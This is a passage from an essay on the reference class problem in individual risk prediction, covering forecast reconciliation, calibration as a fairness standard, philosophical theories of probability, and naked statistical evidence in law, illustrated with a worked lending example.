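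This removes part of Venn's difficulty. A forecaster with enough data doesn't have to choose between the rate for Englishmen and the rate for consumptives, because one model can match both. But multicalibration doesn't determine a unique score for John Smith or Ana. Her lender's additive scorecard and the full table of job type and age each reproduce the default rates for both job types and both age groups exactly, yet the scorecard gives her 23.2% and the table gives her 12%.

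Roth and Tolbert say that the problem arises at scale when two models are consistent with every class anyone has checked, but their predictions differ by more than $\epsilon$ for at least a share $\epsilon$ of the population. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the lender's two models just meet this condition, because their predictions differ by more than five percentage points only for young self-employed borrowers, who are exactly 5% of the total.

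### The reconciliation procedure

The remedy comes from Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*. It uses the disagreement itself to construct a new reference class:

1. Find everyone to whom the two models give scores more than $\epsilon$ apart. If these people make up less than a chosen share $\alpha$ of the population, stop.
2. Split them into two groups, according to which model gives the higher score.
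3. In each group, compare each model's average score with the observed rate.
4. Find the largest error, counting both the size of the group and the square of the miss. Shift that model's scores for everyone in that group by the same amount, so that their average matches the observed rate.
5. Return to the first step.

The scorecard and the full table disagree only on Ana's cell. The observed rate there is 12%, so the procedure lowers the scorecard's estimate to 12% and stops. This is a success, since it corrects an error that the checks on the broad groups didn't detect.

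At least one model must be wrong whenever the disagreement is large. Within either group, one model's score for each person is more than $\epsilon$ above the other's, so their average scores differ by more than $\epsilon$. The observed rate therefore can't be within $\epsilon/2$ of both averages.

Each correction also makes a model more accurate. Suppose a model's average score in a group is too low by $\Delta$, and the procedure adds $\Delta$ to every score $f$ in the group. For a person with outcome $y$, the squared error changes by

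$$(f-y)^2 - (f+\Delta-y)^2 = 2\Delta(y-f) - \Delta^2.$$

The new score is worse for some people. But the average of $y-f$ in the group is $\Delta$ by definition, so the average improvement is $2\Delta^2-\Delta^2=\Delta^2$. If the group is a share $\mu$ of the population, the model's overall squared error falls by $\mu\Delta^2$.

While the disagreement covers a share $\alpha$ of people, one of the two groups contains at least $\alpha/2$ of the population, and one model is off by at least $\epsilon/2$ on that group. Each round therefore lowers one model's squared error by at least $\alpha\epsilon^2/8$ (half that if the procedure rounds its corrections). Squared error can't fall below zero, so the process must end after a limited number of rounds.

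Roth and Tolbert give an example with two models whose squared errors are at most 0.1, about the level of the lender's models. They estimate that making the models agree within 0.05 for 95% of cases, with 95% confidence, takes about 800 rounds and at most 34,000 data points. These figures leave out constant factors. The original theorem includes them and allows up to 25,600 rounds for the same settings, which is still little work for a computer. Neither requirement depends on how many features describe each person. This is surprising because extra features quickly empty the cells of a table, but the procedure avoids that problem by estimating rates only in large groups. It needs fresh data, not the cases used to train the models.

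In practice, agreement comes much faster. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues ran the procedure 4,517 times on five datasets covering subjects such as income, credit and crime. Some pairs of models had no features in common. No run took more than seven rounds, although the theorem allowed at least 344, and squared error generally fell. In nearly every case, no disagreement remained by their measure, but they counted only differences of more than 20 percentage points. Ana's 12% and 23.2% would have counted as agreement from the start.

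Experiments by Behzad and colleagues also show that reconciliation helps people whom one model scores inaccurately. They replaced one model's scores for the second-largest racial group with random numbers. After reconciliation, that model was almost as accurate for the group as the other model. But when a developer reconciles a collection of models one after another, the result can depend on the order. On one dataset, the final squared error was 0.155 in one order and 0.146 in another, so the developer still has to choose which order to use.

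### Two feature lists meet

The lender's scorecard and full table use the same two features. A harder case is a dispute between someone who thinks only job type should count and someone who thinks only age should. Suppose the lender reconciles a model that uses only job type with one that uses only age, sets a tolerance of five percentage points, stops when less than 5% of borrowers are in dispute, and treats its 10,000 records as the whole population.

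The models differ by more than five points for 4,000 people. For self-employed borrowers aged 30 or older, the job-only model predicts 18% and the age-only model predicts 8.1%. The observed rate is 20%, so the procedure raises the age-only score, which is further off, to 20%. For employees under 30, the age-only model predicts 14.5% and the job-only model predicts 8%. The observed rate is 15%, so the procedure raises the job-only score to 15%. After these two rounds, the models differ by no more than five points for anyone.

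| Group | Observed rate | Job-only model, before and after | Age-only model, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, under 30 (Ana) | 12% | 18%, 18% | 14.5%, 14.5% |
| Self-employed, 30 or older | 20% | 18%, 18% | 8.1%, **20%** |
| Employed, under 30 | 15% | 8%, **15%** | 14.5%, 14.5% |
| Employed, 30 or older | 4.8% | 8%, 8% | 8.1%, 8.1% |

Both models are now more accurate, as the theorem guarantees. The squared error of the age-only model falls from 0.0891 to 0.0870, and that of the job-only model from 0.0884 to 0.0872. But the models are no longer calibrated. Each now forecasts between 1,175 and 1,180 defaults where there were 1,000, because the procedure raised two scores that were too low but left the score for older employees at about 8%, which is too high. The lender could fix this by checking more groups.

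Two further results are derived here from the invented table and are not in Roth and Tolbert's paper.

The first is that each corrected model depends on the feature it was meant to exclude. The "age-only" model now gives older borrowers 20% or 8.1% depending on their job type, and the "job-only" model gives employees 15% or 8% depending on their age. This was unavoidable, because the lender needs both features to compute the two original scores that show whether a new applicant belongs to a disputed group. If a law had forbidden the lender to use age, correcting the "job-only" model would have broken it.

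Second, Ana still gets 18% from one model and 14.5% from the other, so at the 15% cutoff she is refused under the first and accepted under the second. The scores are only 3.5 points apart, which counts as agreement, and the procedure never examines her group.

### Agreement on the wrong number

The lender could respond by lowering the tolerance to three points. Ana's scores would then count as a disagreement, but the outcome would be worse for her.

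The job-only model's scores are now too far above the age-only model's for all self-employed borrowers, so the procedure treats them as one group. Their observed rate is 18%, but their age-only scores average 9.7%, so the procedure adds 8.3 points to each of those scores. Ana's age-only score rises from 14.5% to 22.8%. The age-only model now gives everyone under 30 the higher score. Their observed rate is 14.5%, but their job-only scores average 9.7%, so the procedure adds 4.8 points to each of those scores. Ana's job-only score rises from 18%, also to 22.8%.

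The two models now give Ana almost the same score, and the lender refuses her with either, although only 12% of borrowers like her defaulted. The procedure used the rates for the self-employed and for the young but never the rate for people who are both, so it raised Ana's score once for each trait, much as the scorecard did. Lowering the tolerance to one point leaves both scores at 22.8%.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because both models still became more accurate overall. Roth and colleagues say that they guarantee agreement, not truth. They compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God chose the rainy days at random before time began, so that each day's chance is either 0% or 100%. Rainfall records could not distinguish the two worlds. In Ana's case, by contrast, the lender does have records that expose the error.

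Roth and colleagues answer that anyone can contest a model by proposing a better one or by pointing to a large group on which it is wrong. A critic who produced the full table could show that 22.8% is far too high for 500 borrowers, and the procedure would lower both models' predictions for them to 12%. But the critic needs the records and permission to look at job type and age together.

### People who remain in dispute

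Even a successful reconciliation can leave some people with conflicting scores. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, one of the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still disagree, who takes no comfort in the models' agreement about everyone else. They can say nothing about Kasey's true probability, but they reply that few people are in his position, so an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever score is most favourable to them.

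Singh and Castillo tried the second idea on their 78 unreconciled rules by giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any rule assigned. Compared with a typical single rule fitted for accuracy alone, this policy lowered the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. Overall accuracy improved, partly because most released prisoners don't return. They defend the policy with the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused, which is a moral judgment about which errors are worse.

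An institution must know whose scores conflict before it can give anyone the benefit of the doubt. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that European law already requires providers of high-risk systems to give information about individual performance, and that providers can use multiplicity to measure it. For Ana, the useful check would be whether her scores fall on different sides of the cutoff, not how far apart they are. Behzad and colleagues mention a variant of the procedure, by Du and others, that makes models agree on the resulting decisions as well as the scores.

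### Why agreement does not settle the list

The theorem is a strong answer to the worry that equally accurate models can disagree about many people. If two parties share the same data and may use the same facts about people, they can't both keep equally good models that disagree about a large part of the population, unless they ignore evidence that would improve at least one of them. A developer therefore can't justify leaving such a disagreement unresolved by saying that many models were equally accurate.

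The job-only and age-only models disagree for a different reason. Each may use a fact that the other may not. Roth and colleagues explain that multiplicity persists when developers keep to a fixed family of models, such as linear ones, and that their procedure avoids it by producing a model outside the family. This does no harm if a developer chose linear models for convenience, but if a legislature restricted the lender to job type, a model that used other facts would defeat the purpose of the restriction.

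The same difficulty affects their reply to the objection that a model may leave out something crucial about a person. They recommend adding the missing fact to the description, since the procedure works equally well however much the description contains. (Critics also dispute that there is a fixed description of people to start from.) Adding the fact is sound advice about accuracy, and the lender's records support it, because the list with both features has the lowest squared error. But the reply doesn't answer someone who thinks Ana's age should not count for or against her, because that person already knows that age is informative.

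Lenders with the same list of allowed features could still use the procedure among themselves. Models allowed only job type could come to agree on about 18% for Ana, those allowed only age on about 14.5%, and those allowed both on about 12%. The first group of lenders would still refuse her and the other two would accept her, even though the models within each group agreed.

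## The view that no reference class is the correct one

Roth and Tolbert concede that statistical tools alone can't establish which of the three figures for Ana, 18%, 14.5% or 12%, is her real probability of default. Some philosophers go further and argue that none of them is, because Ana has a probability of defaulting only relative to some description of her.

### A problem for every account of probability

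Philosophers usually treated the reference class problem as a defect only of the theory that defines probabilities as frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that each rival theory either has its own version of the problem or avoids it by giving no guidance on what to believe.

The problem is plainest in the frequency theory, since a frequency requires a class. The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted this and held that "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to a single person. The problem remains when some frequentists replace actual records with the rate that an infinite series of cases would approach, since Ana could belong to many such series, and the same cases in a different order can approach a different rate.

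The classical theory, associated with Pierre-Simon Laplace, counts possibilities instead of records. If nothing favours any of $n$ cases over the others, each has probability $1/n$. But someone must decide what counts as a case. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with edges of up to one foot, and asked how likely it is that the next edge will be at most half a foot. If all lengths are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But a cube of that size has faces of at most a quarter of a square foot and a volume of at most an eighth of a cubic foot, so the answer is 1/4 if all areas are equally likely and 1/8 if all volumes are.

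In Rudolf Carnap's logical theory, a probability is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, and a logician can work it out from the structure of the sentences that state them. The probability depends on which evidence is used, and Carnap advised using all of it. It also depends on the language used to state the evidence. Suppose a lender knows of eight borrowers like Ana, of whom three defaulted and five paid on time. Under one of Carnap's rules, the probability that the next one defaults is $(3+1)/(8+2)$, or 40%, if the language has words only for paying and defaulting. Adding a word for paying late, which none of the eight did, lowers the probability to $(3+1)/(8+3)$, or about 36%.

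Karl Popper proposed that a probability is a propensity, a physical tendency of a set-up to produce a result, such as a loaded die's tendency to land on six. If the tendency belongs to a repeatable kind of set-up, we still have to choose whether to classify Ana's loan by job type or by age. Other propensity theorists attach the tendency to the single event in all its detail. This version needs no class, but nobody can repeat the event to measure the tendency. We learn only that the tendency obeys the rules of probability, which gives a lender no reason to base its confidence on it.

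Subjectivists treat probabilities as degrees of confidence. Bruno de Finetti required only that a person's degrees of confidence fit together, so that nobody could offer the person a set of bets that guarantees a loss. A lender can meet this requirement whether its estimate for Ana is 2% or 90%, as long as its other estimates fit. Most people also want confidence to meet other requirements, such as following known frequencies, but then the lender has to know which frequencies to follow. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that interpreting a patient's or a borrower's probability as a degree of confidence doesn't solve the problem, because the hard question is which objective considerations should constrain that confidence.

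Hájek calls the accounts that escape the problem "no-theory" theories. He argues by surveying accounts, so he can't rule out a better one that nobody has thought of yet. An existing candidate is the philosopher David Lewis's view that chances are whatever the best summary of the world's events implies, where the best summary balances simplicity against informativeness. Höltgen remarks that this view depends on there being one clearly best summary. Even if there is one, it seems doubtful that a summary of the whole universe would include a rate for young self-employed borrowers.

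### Conditional probability as the basic notion

Hájek's own remedy is to change which notion comes first. Textbooks start with the probabilities of single events and define the probability of $A$ given $B$ from them:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}.$$

Hájek starts from the left-hand side, partly because a conditional probability can be clear when the quantities on the right are missing. The probability that a fair coin lands heads, given that somebody tosses it, is 1/2, even if there is no such thing as the probability that somebody will toss it.

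On this approach, "the probability that Ana will default" is incomplete without a reference class, just as "the speed of the train" is incomplete until one adds "relative to the platform". The probability is 18% given that she is self-employed, and 12% given that she is self-employed and under 30. Both statements are true, and there is no further fact about which figure is really hers. This resolves the metaphysical problem and agrees with Venn, who had already denied that his two figures for John Smith contradicted each other.

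Hájek concedes that the epistemic problem remains. A passenger doesn't have to choose between several speeds, but the lender has to accept or refuse Ana, and its 15% threshold lies between the two figures. It therefore needs a rule for choosing the condition. Hájek considers rules such as Reichenbach's narrowest class and Carnap's total evidence, and thinks the prospects for a theory of the right class are "dim". Total evidence is the most attractive of these rules, since it seems reckless to ignore something one knows. But it makes the answer depend on which facts the lender happened to record, and it can't help a legislature decide which facts the lender should be allowed to know.

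### Hedden's case for calibration

Institutions more often defend a score by arguing that it is calibrated within each group, such as each race, than by claiming to have found the right reference class, which they rarely do.

This defence became prominent in 2016, when the American news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending. Stewart (2022) recounts in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* that the tool wrongly rated black defendants in Broward County, Florida, as high-risk about twice as often as white ones. Defenders replied that black and white defendants with the same score had reoffended at about the same rate. Researchers soon proved that if a tool is calibrated in two groups, its average scores can't also be equal between the groups both for people who reoffend and for people who don't, unless the groups reoffend at equal rates or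 the tool predicts perfectly.

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) examined eleven proposed standards of this kind and concluded that only calibration could be necessary for fairness. In support of calibration, Hedden argues that if a score of 80% went with a true rate of 50% in one group and 100% in another, a judge would have to know a defendant's group to know what the score was evidence of. Acting on such scores would seem to mean treating people differently because of their group.

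Hedden argues against the other standards with an example about coins. Each person holds a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads, and a model predicts from the labels. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. The expected result in each room is ten heads and ten tails. The model predicts heads for any label above 0.5, so it will be wrong for about three of the ten people whose coins land tails in room A and about four of the ten in room B. These error rates of 30% and 40% differ even though the model's scores are calibrated in both rooms and nobody could ask for a fairer or more accurate model.

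This is a good argument against requiring equal error rates everywhere. Critics summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accept it for coins but deny that it applies to most systems in use today. The important difference for the reference class problem is that each coin has its own chance written on it, while a lender can estimate Ana's chance only from other borrowers.

### What Emily's score means

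In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, the philosopher Lily Hu argues against the usual explanation of why calibration matters, which is that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for members of different groups. In her example, a tool gives the same score, 8, to eight groups of equal size. The table shows how many people in each group have the outcome.

| People with a score of 8 | Aged 35 | Aged 20 |
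|---|---|---|
| Black men | 80% | 100% |
| Black women | 80% | 60% |
| White men | 100% | 90% |
| White women | 60% | 70% |

The tool is calibrated by race, because black and white people with a score of 8 both average 80%. It is calibrated by age for the same reason, and also by race and age combined. But it is not calibrated by sex, because men with that score average 92.5% and women average 67.5%.

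Emily is a white woman of 20 with a score of 8. Averaging the relevant cells gives a range of answers about her.

| Emily described as | Rate |
|---|---|
| white | 80% |
| aged 20 | 80% |
| white and aged 20 | 80% |
| female | 67.5% |
| female and white | 65% |
| female and aged 20 | 65% |
| female, white and aged 20 | 70% |

A judge who hears that the tool is calibrated by race may conclude that Emily's 8 means the same as the 8 of Jamal, a black man of 35. But the rate is 80% among people who share all three of his traits and 70% among people who share all three of hers. The judge's conclusion assumes that race is the right class for both. This is a strong assumption, as Hu points out, because it implies that once the judge knows someone's race and score, no other fact about the person should change the estimate. The table already shows that sex changes it, and data on a fourth trait might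 change the 70% too.

Hu also argues that without the right reference class for each person, calibration can't establish what an individual's score means. But a judge who knew that class could look up its rate and wouldn't need a guarantee of calibration.

Calibration provides more than the dilemma implies. If scores are calibrated by race, a judge who knows Emily's score and then learns only her race has no reason to change the estimate. A developer can check this without knowing the right reference class for anyone. But the guarantee is narrow because judges nearly always learn more than race; Emily's judge, for example, will also see that she is a woman.

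### Calibration in every group

Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group, which limits the obvious fix of requiring calibration in more groups. Suppose a model gives a score of 12% to the 500 borrowers in Ana's cell, 60 of whom defaulted. The 60 defaulters are also a group, with a default rate of 100%, and the other 440 borrowers are a group with a default rate of zero. Anyone can split the people with a given score in this way unless the score is 0% or 100% and correct for all of them.

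If borrowers, like Hedden's coins, were labelled with their true chances, it would be a complete answer to say that nobody could have picked out the 60 in advance. A model that reported those chances would be calibrated, apart from luck, in every group that anyone could name before the loans fell due. But borrowers have no such labels, so the lender can't tell whether the 60 were unlucky or shared a feature that it never recorded. In practice, it has to choose which groups to check, as developers do in multicalibration.

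Stewart shows that when fairness also requires equal error rates, it may be impossible to meet the requirements for every group on a longer list. Removing certain forms of bias between groups when a population is divided one way can make it impossible to remove them when it is divided another way. A tool can also pass separate fairness tests for race and sex and still be biased against black women. This matters in practice because the Broward County data contained a disparity in error rates between women and men similar to the one between black and white defendants.

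### Whether calibration is about groups

A defender of calibration can retreat to the claim that it was never about Emily, and ensures only that scores mean the same for women as a group, or for a woman chosen at random, as they do for men. Hu answers that the tool scores individual people, not women as a group, and that each woman's score depends on all her recorded features. The average woman doesn't exist, so an assurance about her gives actual women little reassurance.

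An example from the philosopher Benjamin Eva, which Hu discusses, illustrates the complaint. An insurer scores drivers by credit rating alone, assigning a 5% accident risk to those with good credit and 10% to those with bad credit. Among young drivers the true rate is 3.75% whatever their credit, while older drivers have rates of 2.5% with good credit and 5% with bad. An older driver with good credit is therefore safer than a young one with the same score. Eva still considers the insurer fair to both age groups, because older drivers with bad credit get an equal advantage. Hu replies that this advantage does not help older drivers with good credit.

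Hedden's position is more careful than the retreat, because he is concerned with unfairness to individuals in virtue of their group. On one reading, this means that a person's group must cause or explain the treatment. Hu objects that calibration data can't establish this. A woman's score may be too high because of her sex, because she is also young, or because of something else that can't be seen in the group average, and the miscalibration could be the same in all three cases. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, also doubts the standard, but because people don't think that a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring entails unfair bias.

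Hu's criticism succeeds against the claim about individual scores, but group averages are still useful. A lender that finds its scores are ten points too high for women on average can correct the error, even if it can't tell any particular woman what her score should have been. Hu allows for this use of calibration, as a diagnostic that can prompt a search for other kinds of unfairness.

### Descriptions chosen for a purpose

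Höltgen accepts that there are no true probabilities to discover, and argues that constructed ones are useful because they let someone forecast how many events in a set will happen without knowing which ones. He calls predictions calibrated on a set when they add up to the number of events that occur in it. If predictions are calibrated on every set of cases with the same stakes, the decision-maker's expected gains and losses will add up to the same total as the actual ones.

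Ana's lender can use this result. Suppose it earns $150 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $850 on each default. A loan to someone with default probability $p$ then has an expected profit of

$$150(1-p) - 850p = 150 - 1{,}000p,$$

which is positive when $p$ is below 15%. That would explain the lender's threshold. Applied to its 10,000 past borrowers, the four feature lists give these results.

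| Feature list | Borrowers accepted | Defaults among them | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features | 10,000 | 1,000 | $500,000 |
| Age only | 10,000 | 1,000 | $500,000 |
| Job type only | 8,000 | 640 | $560,000 |
| Job type and age | 8,500 | 700 | $575,000 |

In every row, the profit forecast from the scores matches the actual profit, because all four lists are calibrated on these records. They still lead to different policies. A lender that wants the highest profit should use both features. A cooperative that wants to lend to as many people as it can without losing money should accept everyone, which requires no features. Neither lender has to believe it knows Ana's real probability. In this sense, Höltgen can say that no algorithm is ideal and that different algorithms suit different goals.

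Höltgen's reasoning works best for someone who makes many similar decisions, such as the lender, whose errors cancel out across 10,000 decisions. He admits that the case is harder when someone faces a few serious choices, such as how to treat breast cancer, because predictions can't be expected to be calibrated on so few cases. He suggests that people should justify and evaluate policies instead of single acts, and that more caution may be sensible when the stakes are high. Loan applicants such as Ana are often in the patient's position, because they may apply only once.

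### Whether the choice is arbitrary

Even if no description is the true one, it doesn't follow that all are equally good. Once a lender has chosen its features and its training population, the records limit what it can reasonably predict. The 500 borrowers in Ana's cell defaulted at a rate of 12%, so a score of 22.8% for them is a mistake whatever the lender's purpose. The table of profits is also a matter of fact. The records can't determine whether to aim for profit or for wider access to credit.

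Höltgen and Williamson (2026), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, argue that belief in true probabilities has allowed institutions to avoid giving reasons. Austria's public employment service built a model to help allocate training, and when critics attacked it, the service replied that the predictions followed "the real chances on the labour market" as far as possible. If such chances existed, a low error rate might show that the model was close to them, and nobody would need to ask much about how its developers had described the job-seekers. If they don't exist, the service has to defend its choice of description.

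Some reasons for or against a description are practical. A description should pick out patterns that will persist, and a very detailed one may not. Höltgen and Williamson imagine a favourable profile that fits only three people among millions, two of whom happened to default. It would be foolish to put the next such applicant's risk at two in three. The choice of years also matters. Höltgen and Williamson trained models to predict income in the four largest US states, using either the latest year of data or the latest four years. For their tuned models, about 10% of the predictions differed by at least 10% between the two versions, though overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy is therefore little help in choosing a period, but a developer can ask which years most resemble those in which people will use the model.

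Other reasons depend on how a society treats people. Stewart borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Wearing size 8 shoes is normally trivial, but if such shoes became almost impossible to find, wearing that size could become an important part of a person's identity and a basis for solidarity. A group that deserves no special attention today may need it later, so Stewart concludes that nobody can settle in advance, without appeal to social context and values, which groups are relevant. Such reasons can support checking a model's errors for a group, or changing which facts the model takes into account.

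Appealing to a purpose is less satisfying when the person who sets it is not the person harmed by the choice. Höltgen and Williamson acknowledge this problem. A model that minimizes average error is useful first of all to the decision-maker and to the population as a whole. It is harder to justify to an individual, because the features used to describe them determine whose records count as similar to theirs. The self-employed applicant of 50 would get his loan from the cooperative, but the lender that uses both features refuses him. The extra $75,000 gives the lender a reason to use those features, but not obviously one that the applicant should accept. If no reference class is correct, the lender also can't tell him that 20% is simply his real risk.

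## The view that statistics about other people are not enough

The self-employed applicant of 50 can still object that other people's defaults count against him. Lawyers and philosophers have argued about a similar complaint for decades, mostly in the context of trials. Naked statistical evidence is a group rate offered as proof about one member of the group, with nothing to distinguish that member from the others. Many people think a court shouldn't find against anyone on such evidence alone, even if the rate is very high. They would require individualized evidence, meaning evidence about what this particular person did, such as an eyewitness report. If they are right about courts, and their reasons extend to risk scores, some features should be kept out of a model however well they predict.

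### The rodeo, the prison yard and the blue bus

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published the best-known example in 1977. As Kotsoglou retells it, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid to get in. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can testify about who climbed the fence. The probability that any one spectator didn't pay is therefore 50.1%. In a civil case, the person suing usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, so the organisers could apparently win against whichever spectator they sued. They could then sue all 1,000 and collect even from the 499 who had paid.

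People remain reluctant to rely on statistics even when the probability is much higher, so a low probability can't be the whole problem. Bolinger's *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence* compares two versions of a case that the legal scholar Charles Nesson introduced in 1979. In the first, 95 of the 100 prisoners in a yard assault a guard while the other five stand against the wall. The security footage is too grainy to identify anyone, and prosecutors charge Alex because he was in the yard. In the second, a single prisoner attacks the guard, and an eyewitness who is right 85% of the time in such conditions identifies Alex. Convicting Alex seems acceptable in the second case and wrong in the first, although he is more likely to be guilty in the first.

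The third example goes back to a 1971 article by the law professor Laurence Tribe. In Harvard's *Blue Bus*, a short problem based on it, a blue bus runs a driver off the road into a parked car. The driver can prove that the defendant operates four-fifths of the blue buses on that route. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson prefers a version with taxis. Mrs. Smith breaks both legs when she swerves to avoid a cab that is weaving across the road. She could see only that it was a cab, and Red Cab runs 60% of the cabs in town.

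Whether a jury may hear such figures is a separate question from whether they are enough for a verdict. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) notes that American judges may exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice substantially outweigh its value. But even if everyone agrees that the figures are correct and that the jury should hear them, the puzzle remains.

### Wells's mock jurors

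In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells tested whether people treat the two kinds of evidence differently. His mock jurors read about Mrs. Prob, who is colour-blind and is suing the Blue Bus Company because a bus killed her dog. Only Blue Bus and one other company use the road. One group of jurors learned that Blue Bus accounts for 80% of the bus traffic on it. Another group learned that an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes' drive away had logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident, and that his log entries were right 80% of the time. Both groups put the probability that a blue bus killed the dog at about 80% on average. But only 8.2% of the first group found the company liable, compared with 67.1% of the second.

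The second group's estimate was, if anything, less well supported. The attendant misrecords one bus in five, but that makes it 80% likely that the bus was blue only if the two companies run equally many buses past him, which the story didn't specify.

*The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010) describes a closer comparison that Wells also tried. In one scenario, an investigator compared tyre tracks from the scene with ten buses from each company. The tracks matched eight of the blue buses and two of the grey ones. In the other, the investigator used a technique that is right 80% of the time and testified that he believed a blue bus was responsible. Jurors again put the probability that a blue bus was responsible at about 80% in both scenarios, but they tended to find the blue bus company liable only when the investigator stated a belief. Wells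 proposed that jurors disregard evidence whose truth doesn't depend on their verdict. If a juror decides that a grey bus killed the dog, the investigator's belief must be wrong, but the tracks still match eight blue buses.

Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, reproduced the effect but found evidence against this explanation. Their jurors accepted a computer program's conclusion about the bus as readily as a human witness's, so distrust of machines doesn't explain the reluctance. Verdicts depended more on how easily jurors could imagine that a grey bus had done it. When the witness conceded under cross-examination that this was possible, fewer jurors found Blue Bus liable, though they reported the same probability as before.

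In South Korea, Seok Dong-heon and Kim Mi-jin repeated the tyre-track comparison with 46 students, in a paper on the Wells effect and the perceived risk of a wrong verdict. The students gave similarly high probabilities in both scenarios, but were again more reluctant to find the company liable when they had only the matching tracks. Tripp's experiment asked 152 psychology students to remember a sequence of two or seven colours while they judged the case. She took the results to support the idea that people reach verdicts by slow, deliberate thinking. This evidence is thin because she divided the students among sixteen conditions, with fewer than ten in each.

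Such experiments show that the reluctance is real, but not that it is justified. Tripp thinks it is an error that probably deprives some people of compensation they deserve. In later experiments, however, jurors who agreed that it is unfair to blame the company for something it only probably did tended to find in its favour. They may have understood the odds but thought that odds alone were not enough to find against the company.

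### Alfred and the choice of a class

Each of the three thought experiments gives a single group and stipulates that nobody knows anything else. In real cases, we usually know more than one group that the person belongs to. Bolinger adds this difficulty to the rodeo case in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*. In her version, only ten of the 1,000 spectators paid, and Alfred, who was there, is a Canadian and a former Boy Scout.

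| Alfred's class | Members present | Members who paid | Chance that a member did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spectators | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| Canadians | 3 | 2 | 33% |
| Former Boy Scouts | 10 | 9 | 10% |

The organisers will quote the first row and Alfred the last. A court has to decide whether 99% is the right rate for Alfred before it can ask whether a 99% group rate is enough to make him pay. The reference class problem therefore gives courts a separate reason for caution, which Colyvan, Regan and Ferson stressed in their criticism of the Shonubi case. It can't be the only reason, though, because people hesitate to convict Alex even when there is no obvious rival class.

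Alfred's figures also show how much information a forecaster can lose by comparing rates one at a time. Roth and Tolbert, who retell the case, treat him as the only Canadian former Boy Scout at the rodeo. If he is, the counts in the table prove that he paid, and all three percentages are irrelevant. Nine of the ten people who paid were Boy Scouts and two were Canadian, so at least one of the Canadians who paid was a Boy Scout, and this can only be Alfred. If eleven spectators had paid instead of ten, the overall rate would be 98.9% and the counts would not determine whether he paid.

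### Causes and counterfactuals

Philosophers have proposed several tests for what naked statistics lack, and these tests have different consequences for which features a model may use. A bail decision illustrates the differences. Suppose a court deciding whether to release a defendant before trial must predict whether he will return for his next hearing. A tool could use the number of court dates he has already missed or the arrest rate in the district where he lives. In invented records, 30% of defendants with two missed dates missed their next one, and so did 30% of defendants from the districts with the highest arrest rates.

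On Thomson's causal test, evidence is individualized if it has an appropriate causal connection with the fact it is supposed to prove. A witness reports a red cab because a red cab was there, but the accident did nothing to give Red Cab its share of the market. The best objection concerns the word "appropriate". Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, reports it using the example of a prison yard where 99 of 100 prisoners took part in an assault. If one of the guilty prisoners had stayed out, the figure would have been 98, so his guilt is one of the causes of the statistic. A defender of the test can reply that the prisoner contributes to the total exactly as the other 98 do, so the total doesn't single him out. This seems right, but it makes singling someone out the real requirement, which the causal test was supposed to explain.

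The test is harder to apply to forecasts, because a hearing that the defendant misses next month can't have caused anything in today's records. Under a strict reading, no feature would qualify. A looser reading would accept features that share a cause with the outcome. If the defendant missed his earlier dates because he works irregular shifts, the same shifts may make him miss the next one. The arrest rate of his district depends mainly on other people's conduct and on where the police patrol. But a district with many arrests may also have poor public transport, which could make him miss a hearing, so the looser reading would probably admit the arrest rate as well as his missed dates.

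David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) proposed testing whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the believer would probably not have held it if it were false. If Alex had stayed by the wall, the eyewitness would probably not have identified him, but he would still have been in a yard where nearly everyone was guilty. Sensitivity also explains the common intuition that someone who reads the winning number in the newspaper knows that a ticket lost, but someone who reasons only from the long odds does not, even if misprints are as rare as winning tickets.

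Chiao objects that sensitivity concerns what would happen in one alternative situation, while a legal system should care about how often a method is right over many cases. Convicting everyone in the yard looks like a hopeless rule because it clears nobody there. If 9,900 people in the nearby town were also under suspicion, the same rule would convict all 99 attackers and one of the 9,901 innocent people. How well the evidence separates the guilty from the innocent depends on the population the investigators started with, which is itself a reference class problem. Chiao accepts that a rule gets no credit for clearing people whom nobody seriously suspected.

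Enoch and his colleagues argue that courts should care about sensitivity because of its effect on incentives, not for its own sake. A penalty deters someone to the extent that breaking the law makes punishment more likely. Suppose an eyewitness would identify Alex 85% of the time if he joined the assault and 5% of the time if he didn't. Joining then raises his chance of conviction by 80 percentage points. If the court instead convicts everyone who was in the yard, joining doesn't change his chance of conviction, so the penalty doesn't deter him. Chiao replies that the size of this effect is an open question, because few people know the rules of evidence and most have moral reasons not to attack a guard.

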